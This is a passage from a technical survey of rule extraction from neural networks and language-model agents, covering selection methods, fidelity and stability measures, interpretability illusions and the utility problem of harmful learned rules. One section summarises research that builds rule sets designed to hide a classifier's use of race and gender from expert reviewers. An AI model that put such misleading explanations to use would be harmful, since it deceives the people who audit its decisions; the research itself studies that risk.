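Another way to decide which rules to keep is to weigh each rule's length against how much it helps. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use software tools. The system compares an agent's failed attempt with a correct one, and a language model writes a rule to prevent the mistake. In one case, an agent searched directly for a medieval prince's maternal grandfather and found nothing. The resulting rule is to look up intermediate relatives first, in this case the mother and then her father. A new rule must improve the result on the query it came from.

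Hundreds of failures produce many overlapping rules. Gao and colleagues choose among them by minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description of the explanation and the data. For a rule set *H* and *n* failures, of which the rules correct *k*, they minimise

α × (total length of the rules) − [*k* log(*k*/*n*) + (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *k*/*n*)].

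The first term is the length of the rules, weighted by α. The second is the length of a record of which failures the rules correct. With base-2 logarithms, the total is in bits.

Suppose ten rules, each 5 units long, correct 80 of 100 failures, and α is 1. The rules cost 50 bits and the record costs 72.2, for a total of 122.2. The system tries removing a rule:

| Change | Rules | Record | Total |
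|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten | 50 | 72.2 | 122.2 |
| Remove a rule that alone corrects 1 failure | 45 | 74.1 | 119.1 |
| Remove a rule that alone corrects 5 failures | 45 | 81.1 | 126.1 |

The system removes the first rule, which costs more than it saves, and keeps the second.

However, recording the outcomes takes the most bits when the rules correct exactly half of the failures, and zero bits when they correct all or none. If the rules correct only 30 of the 100 failures, the record takes 88.1 bits. Removing a rule that corrects 5 failures reduces this to 81.1, and also saves the rule's own 5 bits. Under this formula, removing a useful rule therefore improves the score whenever the set corrects fewer than half of the failures. MaxSynth's score, which adds one for every error, doesn't have this problem.

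Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting no failures would also minimise the second term, but argue that the search never reaches that point because it starts from rules that already perform well. This may hold for the failures that the rules came from, but on new queries the initial rules removed only 1.5% to 11% of the failures, depending on the test.

Using the small model Llama 3.2, the system wrote 72 rules for one benchmark and 151 for another, and the formula pruned them to 67 and 121. This raised accuracy on new queries from 27.6% to 31.1% on the first benchmark and from 54.8% to 56.6% on the second. With no rules, accuracy was 26.5% and 50.1%. When a language model merged the rules instead, accuracy on the second benchmark was 52.1%, lower than with the unmerged rules.

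### Rules that a model still has to apply

RIMRULE stores a symbolic version of each rule, but only to compare rules and find the relevant ones. The agent reads the rules as English sentences in its prompt, so they are closer to written skills than to R in its Python form. Gao and colleagues chose English because they found strict symbolic rules too brittle for loosely worded requests.

An advantage of the looser form is that one model can use rules learned from another's mistakes. Rules learned from Llama 3.2's failures raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the second benchmark from 71.6% to 75.6%, even though GPT-4o is much stronger. On the first benchmark, they lowered its accuracy from 58.1% to 57.4%, which is within the margin of error, while rules learned from GPT-4o's own failures raised it to 60.3%.

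The disadvantage is that the model has to decide how much each rule matters. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RLIE*, tested whether models do this well. They had a language model write up to ten rules for judging texts, for instance whether a hotel review is fake. The model then applied each rule separately to each text and answered +1 (yes), −1 (no) or 0 (the rule doesn't apply). A standard statistical method, logistic regression, learned a weight for each rule and combined the answers:

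probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), where *s* = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *z* is a rule's answer, *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. At the refund desk, suppose "yes" means refusing, *b* is 0, R has a weight of 2, and a rule that favours approval when the customer reports a fault has a weight of 3. For an opened, late item with no reported fault, *s* is 2 and the probability of refusal is 88%. If the customer reports a fault, *s* is 2 − 3 = −1 and the probability falls to 27%, so the shop approves the refund. Unlike a fixed order of priority, this method lets several weak rules outweigh a strong one.

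The comparison covered six tasks and three language models. Combining the rules with learned weights gave higher accuracy than putting all the rules in the prompt in 16 of the 18 cases, the same accuracy in one, and slightly lower accuracy in the other. With DeepSeek V3.2, for example, the weighted rules gave the right answer for 70.9% of hotel reviews, compared with 65.7% for the prompt. Adding the weights to the prompt reduced DeepSeek's accuracy on five of the six tasks. On recognising text written by AI, it fell from 89.6% to 85.2%.

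Models thus seem better at judging one rule at a time than at combining ten. But the weighted method needs a model to judge every rule on every case. If each judgement took a separate 4-second call and the calls ran one after another, ten rules would take 40 seconds per refund. The shop could inspect each decision rule by rule, but it would lose the savings that made extraction attractive.

### Soar rules that loop

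Symbolic rules don't need a language model when they run, but a set of valid rules can still run without making progress. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used language models in *NL2GenSym* to write the starting rules for Soar agents, which normally takes an expert. The agents had to solve water-jug puzzles, such as measuring 1 litre with a 5-litre and a 3-litre jug. The rules propose filling, emptying or pouring, and set which action the agent prefers.

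In their loop, a language model writes the rules, Soar runs them, and a second use of a language model, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests improvements. The system also stores the best rule sets as examples for later attempts. Yuan and colleagues stopped any run that took more than 500,000 steps and counted it as a failure. The results for 100 puzzles, which need 8 steps on average if solved perfectly, were:

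| Rules written by | Success rate | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, after one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full loop | 86% | 14 |
| Qwen-Max, full loop | 91% | 16 |

Without an example, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen-Max wrote a working rule set. The critic mattered most in the full loop. Without it, the agents again took more than 1,000 times as many steps as necessary.

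Rules written by people also led to loops. On the hardest puzzles, they failed more than half the time. Their successful runs on those puzzles averaged about 148,000 steps, so some of the runs stopped at 500,000 steps may have been slow rather than stuck in a loop. An agent that can fill a jug and then empty it again needs rules that favor actions that make progress, and the basic rules did this only weakly.

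Yuan and colleagues deliberately used simple, unoptimised human rules and gave the same rules to the models as their example. The models then received feedback from repeated runs, but no human expert had the same chance to improve the rules. The table therefore doesn't show that models write better Soar rules than people. A fair comparison would give people and models the same examples and number of attempts, and would test their rules on new puzzles. The same applies to written skills, because a skill that a person has revised after watching an agent fail also draws on evidence from those failures.

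### A correct rule and a correct reading of it

A model can also write a correct rule and still get wrong answers from it. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested several systems on adding handwritten numbers in images. In one system, GPT-4o wrote correct programs that called other models to find the digits. The system gave the right sum for only 19.7% of pairs of three-digit numbers and almost never for seven-digit numbers, probably because a detection model often failed to find the digits.

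Chen and colleagues' own system reads the digits with a model that accepts images, then adds the numbers with exact logical rules. It was right for 54.6% of the three-digit pairs and 52.1% of the seven-digit pairs. The same model, trained on three-digit examples to give the sum directly, scored 79.7% on three digits and 1.4% on seven. The exact rules worked for longer numbers without further training, and almost all the remaining errors came from misread digits.

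In this system, however, people supplied the rules in symbolic form. Chen and colleagues list extracting such rules from ordinary language as a limitation of their method and a subject for further work. A language model could mistranslate even the refund policy. Given "no refunds on opened items after 30 days", one model might write `D > 30` and another `D >= 30`. The two versions differ only for opened items bought exactly 30 days ago, so a held-out set without such an item can't show which one the shop meant.

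## How closely extracted rules match their source

Researchers measure several properties of extracted rules separately because tests on held-out cases tend to produce a single score, which can't show how a rule is wrong. A rule might refuse a refund that the model would have approved, or copy a refusal that the model got wrong. It might also come out differently the next time someone extracts it.

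### Five measures

| Measure | Formula or test | R at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | cases that meet the rule's conditions / all cases | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Fidelity | covered cases where rule and source agree / covered cases | 190 / 200 = 95% |
| Accuracy | covered cases that the rule gets right / covered cases | 170 / 200 = 85% |
| Stability | average overlap between the rules from repeated extractions | needs at least two extractions |
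| Readability | no agreed formula; often the number of rules and conditions | 1 rule, 2 conditions |

El Mekkaoui and colleagues list the same five under partly different names, such as completeness for coverage and comprehensibility for readability. In *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) call fidelity arguably the most important, because an explanation that gives different answers from the model can't validly explain it. They also split readability into clarity (the explanation is unambiguous) and parsimony (it is simple). R is simple, but it isn't fully clear until somebody decides whether a torn box counts as opened.

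Coverage is of little use for judging a whole rule set, because a default rule at the end raises it to 100%. Four of the six extraction methods compared in *CORTEX* (2025) produced rule sets that covered every case.

An average fidelity for a whole set can also hide one bad rule. If ten rules cover equal numbers of cases, and nine each agree with the source on 99% of their cases while the tenth agrees on only 60%, the average is still 95.1%. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning about decision trees, therefore attaches a separate fidelity to each leaf of the tree, and so to each rule.

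### Inherited and introduced errors

So far, the ten faulty items have been R's only known mistakes. Suppose a manager reviews all 200 requests that R covers and finds 20 more mistakes, all involving parcels that arrived weeks late. The shop's policy counts the 30 days from delivery, but the model and R both count them from the purchase date.

| Requests | Model | R | Right answer | R's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
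| 170 ordinary late returns | refuse | refuse | refuse | none |
| 20 late deliveries | refuse | refuse | approve | inherited |
| 10 faulty items | approve | refuse | approve | introduced |

An inherited error is a wrong answer that the rule copies from its source, and an introduced error is one that the rule gives where its source was right. The model is right in 180 of the 200 cases (90%), and R is right in 170 (85%). A more faithful extraction could remove the 10 introduced errors, but a rule with 100% fidelity would still make the 20 inherited ones.

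A rule can also correct its source, as the shortened rule list for cars did in Lal and Mithal's tests. When there are only two possible answers, every disagreement is either an introduced error or a correction, so

accuracy of rule = accuracy of source − introduced errors + corrections,

fidelity = 100% − introduced errors − corrections,

where each term is a share of the covered cases. For R, this gives 90 − 5 + 0 = 85 and 100 − 5 − 0 = 95. A rule that introduced errors in 5% of cases and corrected its source in another 5% would be exactly as accurate as the source, but its fidelity would be only 90%.

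Equal accuracy therefore does not prove fidelity, although some studies report little else. The two accuracies do limit how often the rules and their source can disagree. The disagreement rate must be at least the difference between their error rates, and it can't exceed the sum, because they agree whenever both are right. In one test in *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which extracts answer-set programs from neural networks, the network was right in 96.3% of cases and the rules in 94%. The paper treats the rules' accuracy as a sign of high fidelity. Fidelity may be high, but these two figures only place it between 90.3% and 97.7%.

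High fidelity doesn't guarantee good accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Each comparison was scored with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average. The formula scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network itself scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to them scored 0.78. The formula fitted to the network therefore reproduced most of the network's behaviour but lost the part that made the network more accurate than a simple formula.

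### Agreement by chance

R's 95% fidelity is less impressive than it looks. R refuses all 200 requests it covers, so an instruction to refuse everything would do equally well on them. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

On these 200 requests, R refuses 100% and the model refuses 95%, so chance alone would produce 95% agreement and κ is 0.

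Kappa is more informative about a rule set that gives both answers. Suppose the shop adds a default rule that approves every request R doesn't cover, and the model refuses 10 of those 800. The rules and the model agree on 980 of 1,000 requests. Each refuses 20% and approves 80%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, and κ is (0.98 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.94. A program that approved everything would agree with the model on 80% of requests, but its κ would be 0.

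*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses four tests to decide whether a rule describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The rule must have a κ of at least 0.8, its probabilities must correlate closely with the model's, and its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's. It must also still match the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names. This last test excludes a rule that happens to match the intact model while the model relies on something else.

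### How many cases to check

Earlier, 60 random requests without a disagreement were enough to support a limit of 5% on the disagreement rate. Supporting a limit of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299, because if the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 299 random requests would be 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5%.

As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed is 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. At 4 seconds per call, the shop would need 20 minutes to check 300 requests and over three hours to check 3,000. R alone disagrees with the model on exactly 1% of all requests, so a test of 300 would have about a 5% chance of missing the problem.

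The bound assumes nobody has adjusted the rule to fit the test cases, and it applies only to the mix of cases the sample came from. Suppose the shop starts selling headphones that often break, and one in four late, opened returns is now faulty. R's fidelity on the requests it covers falls from 95% to 75%, although neither R nor the model has changed.

Checking every possible input would avoid this problem. NN2Rules matches very small networks exactly by construction. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any ensemble of decision trees, which combines the trees' answers, has an exactly equivalent single tree. They also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble, so probably no method for deciding this is fast in every case.

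In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that deciding whether a set of rules holds for every input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that the rules fail, but every known method of proving that none exists can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

For the proof, Wurm constructs a network whose output can reach 1 exactly when some combination of inputs makes a given logical formula true. Checking the rule "the output always stays below 1" therefore shows whether the formula can be true, so anyone who could check such rules quickly could also solve a standard hard problem in computer science. The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to check. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules formally.

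### Do repeated extractions agree?

Stability is usually a property of the extraction method, so measuring it means running the method several times. *MOSS* (2025) runs a rule learner on many slightly altered versions of a dataset and compares every pair of resulting rule sets with the Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × number of shared rules / (rules in the first set + rules in the second set).

Stability is the average overlap over all pairs of extractions. If the shop extracts five rules on Monday and six on Tuesday, and four are the same, the overlap is (2 × 4) / (5 + 6) = 8/11, or 73%.

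The result depends heavily on what counts as the same rule. A strict comparison treats `D > 30` and `D >= 30` as different, although they almost always give the same answer. El Mekkaoui and colleagues instead compare the answers given by rules extracted after separate training sessions of the network, so that difference would barely affect their measure.

In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a language model extracted rules five times from the same 90 paragraphs of lending policy and found 34 to 36 rules each time. Of the 37 distinct rules, 33 (89%) appeared in all five runs, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. Any two runs overlapped by at least 92%. The final set contained the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs.

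These rules came from a written policy that already states most of them. Rules that describe a model's behaviour have no such text behind them and may well vary more. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) extracted rules from small neural networks trained on medical data in *NeuroRule*. Their method mutates and recombines rule sets and keeps those that best imitate the network. They ran each extraction ten times but measured accuracy and length, which don't show whether the runs found the same rules.

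High stability is also compatible with being wrong every time. A method that always returned "refuse everything" would be perfectly stable.

### The argument from readable rules to a safe model

These measures are often steps in a larger argument:

1. The extracted rules match the model.
2. People can read the rules and check them.
3. Therefore people understand the model's behaviour and can tell whether it is safe.

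Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that their method makes neural networks explainable, and therefore useful where trustworthiness matters most. The argument is appealing because a person can search a rule set for a forbidden condition, such as the customer's nationality, and a program can prove that the rules never refuse an unopened item. Nobody can do either with the weights of a language model.

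A proof about the rules applies to the model only where the two agree. R and its default rule never refuse an unopened item, and they agree with the model on 98% of requests. But the model also refuses ten requests that the default rule approves, and all ten could be for unopened items. *ReasonX* explicitly treats high fidelity as an assumption its users have to make.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

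A copy of a model can match it on familiar inputs but differ on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified the internal values that one attention head uses. One method replaced each value with the centre of its cluster, much as older methods did to extract automata from recurrent networks. Another kept only the main directions in which the values vary.

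With as few as four such directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave a different answer. Another experiment used models trained to predict the next character of Java code. For characters in names that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other programming languages.

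A simplified model can also do better than the original, so someone who studies only the simplified model may overestimate the original. When Friedman and colleagues made an attention head focus entirely on a single token, the simplified model handled deeply nested brackets slightly better than the original.

They suggest that the simplification may drop a feature because it varies too little in familiar data, even though the model needs it for new cases. R lost its condition about faults in a similar way. Including unfamiliar inputs when making the copy might narrow the gap. The models studied were small, and the copies were simplified networks, not rules.

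Kodavanti and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for rules. In one setup, they trained each network on the middle 80% of the data and set aside patients with extreme measurements. On the breast cancer data, the network was right about every familiar test case, so the rules' 94.7% accuracy on those cases is also their fidelity. On the extreme cases, the network was right about 75.9% and the rules were right about 90.9%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 15% of those cases, so fidelity was at most 85%. On the diabetes data, the two accuracies were too close to reveal much about fidelity.

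Kodavanti and colleagues count the rules' better performance on extreme cases as a success, which it is for someone who needs a good classifier. But it is a problem for someone who wants to know whether the network is safe, because the rules don't show that the network is wrong about nearly one in four patients with extreme measurements.

Eshbaugh found that fidelity can fall on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another. He trained a network to predict Californian house prices in the middle 80% of the income range, where a linear formula matched the network with a fidelity score of about 0.65. For the lowest-income tenth, the score dropped to 0.29. For the highest-income tenth, it stayed at about 0.65, even though the network had become worse than the formula at predicting the real prices.

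### Different rules with the same score

Even rules that match the model on every input may not show what its decisions depend on. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. They searched for a rule set that would imitate its decisions without mentioning either, favouring features that people expect to see, such as previous jail time and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw the imitation instead of the classifier's own rules.

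Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that extracted rules can mislead even with perfect fidelity. If other features together reveal a person's race, rules can reproduce decisions based on race by using those features instead. The researchers designed their rules to mislead, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary extraction misleads by accident. But a method that maximises only fidelity won't favour rules that reveal the use of race over rules that hide it when both score the same.

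Researchers sometimes study an open language model, whose weights they can download, as a stand-in for a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds that two models can make matching predictions without relying on the same parts of the input.

Inspecting a network's internal units may not settle which explanation of it is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two internal layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They found many parts of this network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and two different algorithms that each perfectly matched its internal states, even when the researchers changed those states to test the match.

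These explanations all give the same answer to each of the four possible inputs, so they predict the network's answers equally well. But the choice between them matters to someone who wants to change the network and needs to know which part to alter.

### Structure that comes from the observer

An older objection is that some of the structure in extracted rules comes from the person extracting them. Kolen raised it in *Fool's Gold* against methods that extract automata by dividing a recurrent network's internal states into regions.

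He gives the example of a dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer writes `l` at regular intervals if the dot is on the left and `r` if it is on the right. The record contains runs such as `rrrlll`, in which the numbers of `r`s and `l`s differ by at most one. A machine that recognises such records for wheels of every speed has to compare two counts of any size, which no finite automaton can do. If the observer of the same wheel divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the machine has to compare three counts, which takes a still more powerful kind of machine.

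Kolen also describes a network with three internal units that produces output A or B. He started it from 1,000 almost identical states. By the seventh step, some runs produced A and others B, and by the fiftieth, their states had spread over the network's whole range. An extraction method would group the 1,000 starting states into one region and treat them as a single state, even though they lead to different outputs. Using smaller regions would delay this divergence but not prevent it.

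His chaotic network is a constructed example, and networks trained on simple languages may behave much better. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000, and appeared to emulate finite automata. Weiss and colleagues' method also avoids part of the problem, because every state of the final automaton corresponds to a sequence that the network classified.

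### Rules too long to read

The second premise of the argument fails if the rule set is too long. NN2Rules needed 12,802 rules to match one tiny network exactly. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite an experiment in which people had more trouble working out a model's answer when the explanation was longer. The shop could run a similar test by giving a clerk the rules and 20 requests and counting how many of the rules' answers the clerk predicts correctly.

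Rule sets can sometimes be made shorter without losing fidelity. When Kodavanti and colleagues rewarded rule sets only for agreeing with the network, the sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and how they divided it. When they also rewarded brevity, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 14. In the breast cancer test described above, the average fell from 38.6 conditions to 1.5, while fidelity on familiar cases stayed at 94.7%. But such a short rule set can't show what the network does in the other 5.3% of cases.

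Another option is to write separate rules for small groups of similar cases. Ras and colleagues note that such local rules are more faithful than rules that cover all possible inputs. But a reader who has only local rules has no overview of the model.

### Running the rules in place of the model

Kolen notes that his objection may not matter when engineers train a network only to design an automaton, since they throw the network away after the extraction. The shop could likewise let the rules decide every refund and switch the model off.

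Replacing the model with the extracted rules removes the objections that concern the model. Nobody needs to know which of several explanations describes the model's internal workings, or whether the observer contributed some of the structure. Rules that hide the model's use of race no longer mislead anyone about the system in use, because they are now that system. They may still discriminate through features that reveal race, but people can test for that directly.

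Long rule sets are still hard to read, and R still makes its 20 inherited and 10 introduced errors. The choice between rule sets with similar scores also matters more, because the chosen set is now used to decide real cases. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) compares rule sets that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Their accuracy ranged only from 0.56 to 0.65, but they varied significantly on measures of fairness by race and gender. Those rules were learned from data rather than extracted from a model, but extracted rule sets with equal fidelity could differ in the same way.

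Replacing the model doesn't solve the problem of new inputs either. Kodavanti and colleagues' rules were usually more accurate than their networks on extreme cases, whereas most of Friedman and colleagues' simplified models did worse than the originals on new patterns. The shop would have to test its rules on unusual requests to find out which result applies. It would also lose an easy way to spot errors. While the model is running, its outputs differ from R's on the ten faulty items, but once it is off, the shop has to rely on complaints or manual checks to find them.

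The shop would probably let R decide the 200 requests it covers and leave the other 800 to the model, whose behavior on those requests R doesn't describe. With a written skill, the shop can't switch the model off for any request.

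## What it means for a rule to cause harm

If the shop uses R to decide the 200 requests it covers, the shop saves about 13 minutes of computing and gets 30 decisions wrong. A rule can waste time, lower accuracy, interfere with other rules or injure the people it is applied to, and it can do harm in one of these ways while helping in another. Whether R is harmful therefore depends on what the shop measures and on what would happen to those requests without R.

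### Harmful compared with what?

Markovitch and Scott (1993), in *Information Filtering*, define harmful knowledge as knowledge whose removal would improve a system's performance. A rule's gain is the system's performance with the rule minus its performance without it on the same tasks, so a harmful rule has a negative gain.

At the refund desk, "without the rule" can mean several things. If the shop has switched the model off and approves whatever no rule refuses, removing R means approving all 200 requests. If the model is still running, removing R means that the model decides them. The shop could also replace R with a better rule. R gets 170 of the 200 right, and the alternatives compare as follows:

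| What decides the 200 requests instead of R | Right decisions | R's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the shop approves them all | 30 | +140 |
| The model | 180 | −10 |
| R with an exception for faulty items | 180 | −10 |
| R with that exception, counting days from delivery | 200 | −30 |

R is very useful compared with having no rule and harmful compared with the other three. Each comparison is valid, but for a different question. A shop deciding whether to switch R off today should compare it with whatever would replace it. For a written skill, the right comparison is usually with the model's score without the skill.

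Comparing R only with the model leaves out every error R inherited from it. The 20 customers whose parcels arrived late would get the same wrong refusal from the model, so by this comparison R does them no harm, even though the shop's policy entitles them to a refund. Comparing R with a better rule does count their losses, but almost any rule looks harmful next to the best one imaginable. That comparison is fair only if somebody has the better rule or could write it with reasonable effort.

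A claim that a rule is harmful should therefore specify the alternative, the cases, the measure and the other rules in use.

### The utility problem

Researchers first encountered harmful rules as rules that slowed programs down. PRODIGY, a planning program from the 1980s, searched for a series of actions that would reach a goal, such as stacking blocks in a certain order. Its learning component, PRODIGY/EBL, used explanation-based learning to produce control rules, which make the planner select, reject or prefer an option at a given step. Each rule was meant to reduce fruitless search.

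But the planner also has to check whether a rule applies, and it pays for the check even when the answer is no. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore required a rule's cumulative benefits to outweigh the cumulative cost of testing whether it applies. Steven Minton turned this into a measure of a rule's utility:

utility = (average savings × frequency of use) − average matching cost.

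Suppose the refund desk takes 1 millisecond to check R's conditions. R applies to 20% of requests and each time saves the 4,000 milliseconds the model would have taken, so its utility is 0.2 × 4,000 − 1 = 799 milliseconds per request. A rule that applies once in 10,000 requests saves an average of 0.4 milliseconds per request but takes 1 millisecond to check, so it adds 0.6 milliseconds per request. A rule has to apply at least once in 4,000 requests to break even.

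A loss of 0.6 milliseconds hardly matters, but a system that learns from every case can accumulate thousands of such rules. If the shop checked 5,000 non-overlapping rules like this on every request, the model would handle half as many requests, but the average request would take 3 seconds longer. This could happen even if every rule were accurate. The utility problem is that finding and applying learned knowledge can take more time than it saves.

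PRODIGY/EBL used the example that produced a rule to estimate how much time the rule would save, and credited the rule with that amount each time it applied. It measured the time spent matching the rule's conditions directly, and discarded the rule once this total exceeded the total time saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, summarises the experiments in Minton's 1988 book, which used several hundred problems about stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY/EBL typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, the planner ran two to three times as fast as before, close to its speed with rules written by people. Both discarding rules and simplifying their conditions were critical to this result.

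Zito-Wolf points out that good control rules should produce more than a constant speedup. If a rule reduces the options at each step from four to two, a search eight steps deep has 256 paths instead of 65,536, and the advantage grows with each additional step. The published results did not clearly show this growth.

### When learning pays

Most of the useful rules in Minton's tests came from failed choices, or from actions that undid earlier progress, rather than from successes. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) attributes this to the structure of the explanations from which the rules are compiled. In a recursive explanation, a step depends on another step of the same kind. For example, a planner could clear the bottom block of a tower because it had cleared the block above, and could clear that one because it had cleared the next. A rule compiled from this explanation has conditions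 for every block and fits only towers of that height. The explanation of a failure is often shorter. If the planner failed because it tried to lift a block with another block on top, the resulting rule applies to towers of any height.

According to Etzioni, PRODIGY/EBL works when it finds nonrecursive explanations. If so, a program could find good rules by analysing the definition of a problem, without solving any examples. He built such a program, STATIC, and it matched PRODIGY/EBL in each of Minton's domains. *STATIC* (Etzioni, 1991) reports that the program acquired its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY/EBL, and that the planner ran up to three times as fast with them as with PRODIGY/EBL's rules.

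In *COMPOSER*, Gratch and DeJong (1992) doubted that this explanation was enough. STATIC and PRODIGY/EBL could produce very different rules, so comparing them didn't isolate the effect of avoiding recursion. Gratch and DeJong therefore added Etzioni's criterion to PRODIGY/EBL and tested the result in three domains. Their own system, COMPOSER, which keeps a rule only after a statistical test of its benefit, did better in all three. In one domain, where both earlier systems had learned harmful rules, COMPOSER adopted no rules.

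Narrow rules are a common cause of low utility because they take time on every case but rarely save any. *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, by Etzioni and Minton, observes that explanation-based learning often produces such rules.

### Expensive chunks

Even a rule that applies often can slow a system down if its conditions are hard to check. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured this in Soar, whose chunks replace a stretch of problem solving with a single rule. They counted how many actions Soar took before and after learning, and how long each action took:

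| Task | Actions fell by a factor of | Time per action rose by a factor of | Speed after learning (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 2-Queens | 5.2 | 17 | 0.32 |
| Grid | 13.5 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Eight puzzle | 6.5 | 7 | 0.99 |
| Water jugs | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.3 |

Learning always reduced the number of actions, but in the magic square task, five chunks made Soar four times slower overall. On two other tasks, Soar became about five times faster.

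The slowdown comes from the number of ways a rule's conditions can partly match. For example, a rule might recognise a path of two steps from the current position. If point B connects to C, D and E, the matcher has to follow all three connections. With three onward connections at every point, it could have to try 59,049 paths for a rule that recognises ten-step paths. A reasoner solving the original problem can use advice about which direction looks promising, but the matcher cannot, because Soar checks conditions by a fixed procedure that its knowledge cannot influence. In the worst case the matching problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every rule.

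Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks in only four of several dozen tasks in Soar's history. But nobody could predict when one would appear, so nobody could guarantee Soar's speed. As they describe it, Soar also couldn't remove these chunks, because chunking only adds rules and Soar cannot inspect the rules it has stored.

They restricted the language in which people describe tasks to Soar, ruling out descriptions that lead to chunks that are slow to match. The computation needed to match a chunk then grows at most linearly. The restricted language is less expressive, which makes some tasks harder to describe. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* aims for a different guarantee, that using a rule never takes more computation than the problem solving it came from. It notes that heuristic methods for making learned rules more efficient cannot guarantee this.

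Matching R takes little computation because it involves only two fields of one request. Matching a rule that flags three requests from the same address within a month requires comparing requests with each other. Without an index of addresses, a program that tried every combination of three requests among 1,000 would check about 166 million combinations.

### Correct knowledge can be harmful

*The Role of Forgetting in Learning* (Markovitch and Scott, 1988) describes experiments in which a program learned to find its way through networks of possible states. Most of what it learned had negative value, even though all of it was correct and came from solving similar problems. The value of a piece of knowledge depended on what else the program knew. Deleting knowledge at random sometimes improved performance substantially.

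*Utilization Filtering*, by Markovitch and Scott, describes one way a stored rule can cause harm. Suppose a program has to find a courier who serves the customer's town and can deliver a replacement the same day. A stored rule immediately lists the couriers who serve the town, but none of them offers same-day delivery. The program then backtracks and tries its original, slower rules, which produce the same couriers, and they all fail again. The stored rule therefore adds work when the search fails, although it saves time when the search succeeds. Markovitch and Scott estimated how likely a step was to fail and ignored the stored results when failure was likely. This improved performance by a factor of 3 without deleting any rules.

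More training can make the problem worse. In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry had a program keep every control rule it learned and measured the work it needed to solve a fixed set of test problems. In a small language parser, the work was lowest after four training problems and then rose steadily. With problems about family relationships, it was lowest after three. When the program had to build block towers of different heights, rules learned from the harder towers interfered with solving the easier ones. When the towers were all the same height, the program learned everything it needed from the first problem, and the work stayed level afterwards.

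Holder and Chaudhry compare this to overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents of its training data for general patterns. The comparison fits rules that steer a search, since such a rule may reflect which problems happened to come up in training. It fits Markovitch and Scott's couriers less well, because the stored rule in that example is true in general and is harmful only when combined with the program's search method.

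### Rules that are harmful only together

Suppose a planner has two control rules that each prevent the same fruitless search. The search takes 100 milliseconds, and matching each rule takes 60. Either rule alone saves a net 40 milliseconds. With both rules, the planner still avoids only 100 milliseconds of search, but matching takes 120, so the planner is slower than with no rules.

PRODIGY/EBL treated rules as if they didn't interact, so when two rules saved the same 100 milliseconds, it could credit each with the full amount. Gratch and DeJong found that it could end up with a planner as much as ten times slower than the one it started with. Zito-Wolf describes the opposite mistake, in which the system underrates good rules because weak rules dilute the savings attributed to the good ones.

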